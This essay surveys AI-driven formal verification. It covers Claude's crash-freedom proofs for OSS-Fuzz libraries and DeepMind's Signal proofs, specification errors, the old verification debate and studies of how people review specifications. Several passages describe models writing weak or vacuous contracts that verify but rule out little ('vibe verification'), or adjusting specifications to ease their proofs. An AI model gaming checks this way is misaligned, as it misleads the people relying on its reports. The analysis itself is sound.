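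The operating-system kernel seL4 is the usual example of how much work expert verification takes. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. When seL4's developers published the proof in 2009, they listed its assumptions, including that the compiler, the handwritten assembly code and the hardware were correct. A kernel failure caused by a faulty chip would therefore not refute the proof. Later work by the same community extended the proof to the compiler's output, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct.

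Errors of this kind are still being found. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that Lean programs depend on to run. Such errors would occur however good the contract was, so they should be excluded when judging model-written contracts. The relevant examples so far are therefore the missing guarantee in IronFleet, the tautology in Chapar and the WPA2 proof.

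### Claude and 123 open-source libraries

In two large projects from autumn 2026, agents wrote more proof than any team of experts could have, but people supplied most of the intent.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library. An automatic conversion turned each test into a formal statement.

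EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property. For each of 239 tests h,

$$\forall x:\; |x| < 64\text{ MB} \Rightarrow h \text{ exits normally on input } x,$$

which means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing tries many values of x, and the proof covers all of them up to the size limit. The proofs run to about 180 million lines for Rocq, the current name of Coq.

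This approach avoids most of the problems described in earlier sections. People had written the tests for a different purpose, so a model couldn't have adjusted them to make its proofs easier. "Doesn't crash" also means the same thing for a font library as for an XML parser, which leaves little room for misreading the task. The specifications also reject faulty code. OpenNET reports that while constructing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

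The drawback is that the specifications cover little of what the libraries are meant to do. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the property, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the output. Similarly, Dafny rules out bad array indices even in a method without an `ensures` clause. Such proofs are very valuable for security, because memory errors cause many of the most serious attacks, but they don't show that the libraries work.

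The project went further for zlib in the Linux kernel, where Claude proved that the code conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. The requirement again came from outside, but someone or something had to translate its prose into logic, which can introduce the usual specification errors.

All 239 proofs also assume the same model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux, so one error in the model could affect every result. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program under Linux and noted that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

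### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The Signal project needed a more ambitious specification, because "messages stay private" has no standard formal meaning, unlike "doesn't crash". *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's system of the same name verified parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The privacy properties include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after an attacker steals keys.

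In the project described in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), an agent guided by people wrote the specifications in Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to the announcement Schneier quotes. Other agents then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, confirmed it against the approved specification. The proof-writing agents therefore couldn't weaken the specification.

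The technical report by Chaudhuri and colleagues describes about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the summary attached to the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million". Nobody has to read the proofs as long as Lean's kernel works. People do have to read the trusted part, about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. This is only 0.4% of the total but three times the length of seL4's C code, and an error in it could go undetected even if every proof checks.

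To test the specification, DeepMind put two long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. Schock (2026) reports, in a German article also called *AlphaProof Code*, that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failed proof would have been.

Two bugs are a small sample, however. A specification that catches only 30% of realistic bugs would still catch both bugs in a random pair 9% of the time. These two were also publicly known rather than random, so the people and models writing the specification may have had them in mind. A test with bugs chosen by somebody who hadn't seen the specification would be stronger evidence.

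The proofs cover a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels, such as running time, that can leak secrets. Some of these gaps are the same type as the one in the WPA2 proof. For example, if a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though every theorem about Signal would still be true.

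Signal's staff gave feedback on the method, and DeepMind has published the specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for omissions. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) had found no reproduction by other researchers as of 14 November, but that was only four days after the announcement.

### What the precedent implies for models

If experts make these mistakes too, it seems unfair to demand perfect contracts from a model. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would much rather have proved AI-written code than handcrafted code "with all its artisanal bugs". Most software has no formal specification, so a contract that captures most of the task is an improvement even if it misses a clause. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by people with years of experience in formal methods, warns that formal code can be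 sloppy, and they admit to having written some of it. On short functions, models may already do as well as the people who wrote CLEVER's references, half of which were arguably wrong.

I would accept this as an argument against perfection, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal.

 

The experts' specification errors were at least partly independent of their code. IronFleet's code handled duplicate requests although its specification didn't require it, so the gap did no harm. Training on verifier acceptance gives a model no such reason to do more than the contract requires, as Tan's cowbell program showed. When one model writes both the contract and the code, a single misreading can also cause matching mistakes in both, which Fonseca and colleagues consider unlikely in their redundancy argument.

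Experts also have reputations to protect, which can lead them to address errors or to resist criticism. IronFleet's developers answered the criticism and documented the gap. Symbolic Software (2026) says that after it published five vulnerabilities in the libraries of Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography, Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. This is one party's account, and Cryspen has published a long reply. Still, there was a named company to complain to and an outsider with a motive to look for errors. A contract that a model writes for an internal tool usually has neither, and models can write such contracts much faster than anyone can review them.

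Years of use can fail to expose a specification error. Millions of people used WPA2 for 12 years after the proof before anyone published the attack. Use helps mainly when it produces material that a later specification can draw on. The maintainers of the OSS-Fuzz libraries, for example, had accumulated fuzz tests long before Claude proved anything about those libraries. A program that a model has just written has no such history, so its specification has to come from the request alone.

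## Whether any automatic check can certify intent

The request "remove duplicates from this list" has two sensible readings. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person wants a single copy of each element, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another wants to drop every element that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses this example to show how code can look right and still not be what somebody asked for. In Dafny, with input `s` and result `t`, the readings differ in one clause:

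```dafny
  // One copy of each element
  ensures forall x :: x in t <==> x in s

  // Only the elements that occur once
  ensures forall x :: x in t <==> multiset(s)[x] == 1
```

Either contract is demanding once it also requires that `t` have no repeats, but each is wrong for one of the two people. A model can write correct code for either one, and Dafny will accept it. Neither contract is vacuous, both reject mutants that lose elements, and an English translation of either would seem to match the request.

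### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a check certifies a contract only if its approval is never mistaken. The argument that no automatic check can do this for every request runs as follows:

1. A checker's verdict depends only on the artefacts it receives, such as the request, the contract, the code and the tests.
2. Two people can supply the same artefacts and want different programs.
3. The checker therefore gives both people the same verdict.
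4. A contract that captures what one of them wants doesn't capture what the other wants, so an approval is wrong for one of them.

The first premise covers language models as well as verifiers, because even if a model answers at random, both people face the same probabilities. The second needs only one example, and "remove duplicates" provides it. The third follows from the first two. The fourth holds because the two contracts require different results for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The checker can avoid the mistake by not approving, but then the person whose contract is right doesn't get a certificate either.

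A human colleague who sees only the request and the files has the same limitation as an automatic checker. The person who made the request is better placed because they can look at [1, 2, 3, 4] and know whether it is what they wanted.

The argument also doesn't show how often people differ. Almost everybody who asks for the largest element of a list wants the same thing. But the duplicates example is realistic. In the 2024 experiment on Dafny contracts, Lahiri reports that one task was to remove every element that has a duplicate, and GPT-4 wrote a contract for keeping one copy. The verifier accepted that contract, although human reviewers had marked it as wrong and the task's test cases also exposed the error.

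A postcondition written to settle the ambiguity can leave other behavior unspecified. Lahiri's Python version of the second reading requires every element of the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every such element to be in the result. It correctly rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] but accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because it doesn't limit how many times an element can appear in the result.

### Undecidability is a separate limit

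People sometimes also argue that automatic checking can't succeed because questions about programs are undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The contract "always returns 0" is an example. For any program M, a second program can run M and then return 0. The second program meets the contract exactly when M finishes, so a tool that could always decide whether programs meet this contract could also decide whether any program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Comparing contracts has a similar limit, because no algorithm can decide every implication between statements about whole numbers that use quantifiers, addition and multiplication.

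These theorems explain why a verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement. It can still prove a great many others, and the theorems don't apply to finite problems. For example, there are 111,111 lists of at most five digits, and a tool could run both versions of "remove duplicates" on every one. The two versions would give different results for the 75,010 lists with a repeated digit. This test would show every difference between the programs on these lists, but not which program the person wants. Even a tool that could solve undecidable problems couldn't determine that.

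Lahiri's 2024 paper states that there is "no algorithmic way" of ensuring that a specification matches the user's intent, because people express intent informally and a specification is formal, not because the question is undecidable. Informality causes much of the problem, but a fully formal request can also be wrong, as when someone writes a formula with `==>` but meant `<==>`. The 2026 article's claim that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness covers this case too.

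### Verification's critics, 1979 to 1989

The gap between intent and specification was part of a bitter dispute long before language models. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. They thought this was self-evident. They wondered how it fitted the views of people who wanted programming to be fully formal, but didn't regard it as a reason to reject verification.

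De Millo and colleagues also argued that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if the two have independent origins. In practice, when a program fails, developers revise it in light of the specification, or revise the specification in light of the program. De Millo and colleagues accepted that developers have to work this way, but neither document is then an independent check on the other. A model does the same, much faster, when it revises its contract and code together until the verifier accepts them.

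De Millo and colleagues argued mainly that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which other mathematicians read the proof, rework it and use the result. They thought nobody would do that for a proof about payroll software, especially at the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. They also predicted, wrongly, that a verifier would never accept a complex real-life program. A small program can now check a proof, so nobody has to read it. Their argument works better for specifications, which people still have to read. In their analogy, the specification corresponds to the theorem and the program to its proof.

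Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, thinks it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. In his view, it contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with an unrealistic position that only the most naive advocates held. The blog post *discussion about proving again* (2022) restates the case and still puts the complexity of real systems first, describing what counts as correct for them as "very case based".

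*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the clearest early account of what a proof establishes, which is that two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, are compatible. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

In Smith's example, the specification for a program that factors a number C asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, as the specification allows. If the specification's author then adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 would rule that out, but then no program could succeed for C = 7, so the specification would also need a precondition. Each repair comes from somebody who looks at a result and recognises that it isn't what they meant.

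The list of repairs to a specification for an everyday object has no obvious end. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that specifies a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power consumption and a price. The contract should also exclude a cold plastic bag and a refrigerator that throws projectiles across the kitchen. It can also be too strong, because a good refrigerator fails the temperature clause if its owner unplugs it. People use common sense to fill in what a contract leaves out, and Smith thought the programs of 1985 had none. Language models have a good deal of it, so they guess unstated requirements much better than Smith could have expected.

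Smith also asks whose intent counts. In one example, the public wants peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician writes a program to distinguish two volts from four. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without achieving anything the public wanted.

Smith's paper also raises the problem of incomplete models of the world, which has little to do with intent. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Everybody involved wanted the station to detect missiles and ignore the moon, but the designers' model did not include lunar reflections, so a proof based on that model would not have accounted for them either.

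James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) concentrates on this gap between a formal description and a physical machine. Fetzer, a philosopher, argued that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but can't guarantee how a program will perform, because programs cause things to happen in hardware. In the earlier terms for verified systems, his argument concerns the assumptions A, not the specification S. Flawless hardware would remove Fetzer's worry, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two readings of "remove duplicates".

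Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed to guarantee how hardware would behave. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* partly supports him by quoting Hoare's statement that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. But Hoare's 1969 paper also made the result depend on the compiler and hardware.

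The logician Barwise offered the most useful resolution, arguing that a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of a program and a machine. A gap between model and reality exists wherever people apply mathematics, and evidence that the model fits can justify trusting the result without making it certain. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter rebuttal of the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any real program meets it. This refutes the literal claim, but only with a vacuous specification.

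### Ways around the argument

One can sometimes make the premises of the argument from differing intents false, most directly by asking the user a question. TiCoder, which Lahiri and colleagues developed, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a test and asks whether the output is right. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no rules out the programs that keep repeats.

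An answer of this kind gives the checker a new artefact. The two people who read "remove duplicates" differently would give different answers for the test [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so the checker would no longer receive the same input from both. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. That is a large gain from a few questions, though they still misjudged about one case in six.

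Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out the right possibility from more than a million, but only if the system considers it. TiCoder finds its questions by comparing candidates, so if every candidate keeps one copy of each element, the comparison won't produce a question about whether to remove every copy of a repeated element. If a model adopts that rarer reading in 5% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Two people who agree on every test could still differ on an untested input, however many tests they answer. The remaining differences tend to be smaller and rarer, which is often good enough.

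A second way around the argument is to certify less. Hardly anybody wants a library to crash on a malformed file, so the crash-freedom proofs for open-source libraries need very little information about intent. There are exceptions, such as a program that should stop at once when it detects corrupted data. The two readings of "remove duplicates" also share some requirements. Under both, the result has no repeats, contains only elements of the input, and includes every element that occurs exactly once in the input. A tool could prove these properties for both people without knowing which reading either meant. However, the resulting contract would permit both [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4], so it would be underspecified for each person.

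A good enough model could perhaps predict what people want, but its approval would be a well-founded estimate, not a certificate. Suppose 95% of those who write "remove duplicates" want one copy of each element. A model that always assumes this will be right 95% of the time, and more often if it can also read the surrounding code or earlier messages. For many purposes that is excellent evidence of intent, better than a contract written by a hurried user. But the other 5% receive the same approval with the same stated confidence. Prediction also assumes that there is an intent to predict. Somebody who has never thought about whether the result should keep the original order has no hidden preference for the model to discover, and will have to decide.

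People can also agree to let a document settle the matter. In a programming contest, the judge's tests decide which answers count, and contestants accept this even when a test is odd. A network protocol's published standard plays a similar role. The 3DGen system, described in Lahiri's article, uses models to translate such standards into a specification language, from which a compiler produces verified parsers. It has done this for 20 formats. If everybody treats the formal specification as authoritative, there is no separate intent to capture, and a proof of conformance is enough. However, any mistake in the specification then becomes correct by definition. If the English standard is still the authority, the original argument still applies to its translation into logic.

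### Putting people in charge of the specification

When no document has that authority, somebody has to review the specification. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype that GitHub's research group published in November with Microsoft Research, builds its process around this review. Its developers warn against "vibe verification", in which a model that writes its own specification, or is tuned to produce proofs, ends up with statements that verify but rule out almost nothing. They consider a passing check on the wrong specification worse than no check, because it looks like assurance.

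In PDD Kit, a planning agent reads the existing code, asks the team questions and records the answers in a plain-language document called an intent artifact. Two reviewers must approve it. The tool turns the parts it can formalise into Verus contracts, which coding agents must satisfy. Tests cover the rest, such as third-party cryptography. If the specification contradicts itself, the team must decide how to resolve the contradiction. The tool labels every result to show whether it rests on a proof or on tests.

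This gives the contract a source outside the code, which most of the systems described so far lack, but the English must still be translated into Verus clauses. GitHub Next says that users need no background in formal methods, so the reviewers who approve the English may be unable to tell whether the clauses match it. The English can also be too weak. One of the project's examples, "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", by itself permits a system that never issues a token, just as the earlier contract for `Search` permitted a search that always fails.

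Other writers would change how people report a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) names two questions that a proof checker can't answer: whether the formal model represents the real code, and whether the specification describes what people want. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. Before proving anything about a concurrent queue, for example, someone has to decide whether the goal is memory safety or first-in, first-out order, and whether memory allocation can fail.

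Tolmach and Klaus's best example comes from mathematics. A model had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable, just as an impossible precondition lets a method return anything. They also cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time.

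Keles (2026) wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program they verified. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles proposes that every claim come with a list of what is proved, what is trusted and what is neither. Researchers who verified a compiler or kernel by hand staked their reputations on not having proved something trivial, and others reviewed and built on their work. Keles thinks AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than that kind of scrutiny can cover.

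The rewording takes almost no effort. Like back-translation, it can expose an error such as the missing century rule in `IsLeap`, but only if readers notice it.

### How accurately people read specifications

The experimental evidence on this is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid, written in signal temporal logic, which describes what must hold at what times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win the game and, if not, whether the specification allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. This is very close to asking whether a contract is too weak or impossible to satisfy.

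Participants scored 45% on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval and were usually right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed a loss, perhaps because they stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

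Translating the formulas into English didn't measurably help, although participants preferred it. This is a reason for caution about any process that relies on people reading translated contracts. In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley and colleagues (2024) found an average accuracy of 65%. Active learning exercises, with or without feedback, made no significant difference.

These participants were new to the task, and rules about movement over time are probably harder to judge than a postcondition for `Max`. Siu and colleagues summarise an earlier study of students taking a course on the specification language Z. The students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, but none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's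 own authors.

Careful reviewers still find errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, compares a human review of 300 reference problems with attempts to prove theorems about them. Together, the two methods found specification errors in 14 problems. Reviewers alone found nine of these, all cases where a proof of the wrong statement had succeeded. Both methods found another three, and proof attempts alone found two that had passed review. If the two methods miss errors independently, the usual estimate of the total is 12 × 5 / 3 = 20, which would leave about six errors that neither found. This is only a rough guess because the numbers are small, and it would be too low if some errors are hard for both methods to find.

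Automatic hints can help a reviewer find unfaithful statements, but a statement that raises no hints still needs review. *ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for reviewing Lean statements, searches for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. In 45 of the 47 cases where it found one, the statement was unfaithful. These and weaker hints together exposed at most 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the other unfaithful statements were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which a reviewer could discover only by reading the informal text.

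Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications, with examples of the behaviour each allows, and asking which is valid, instead of asking whether a particular one is. For "remove duplicates", a reviewer would see the outputs [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4] side by side and pick one without reading a quantifier.
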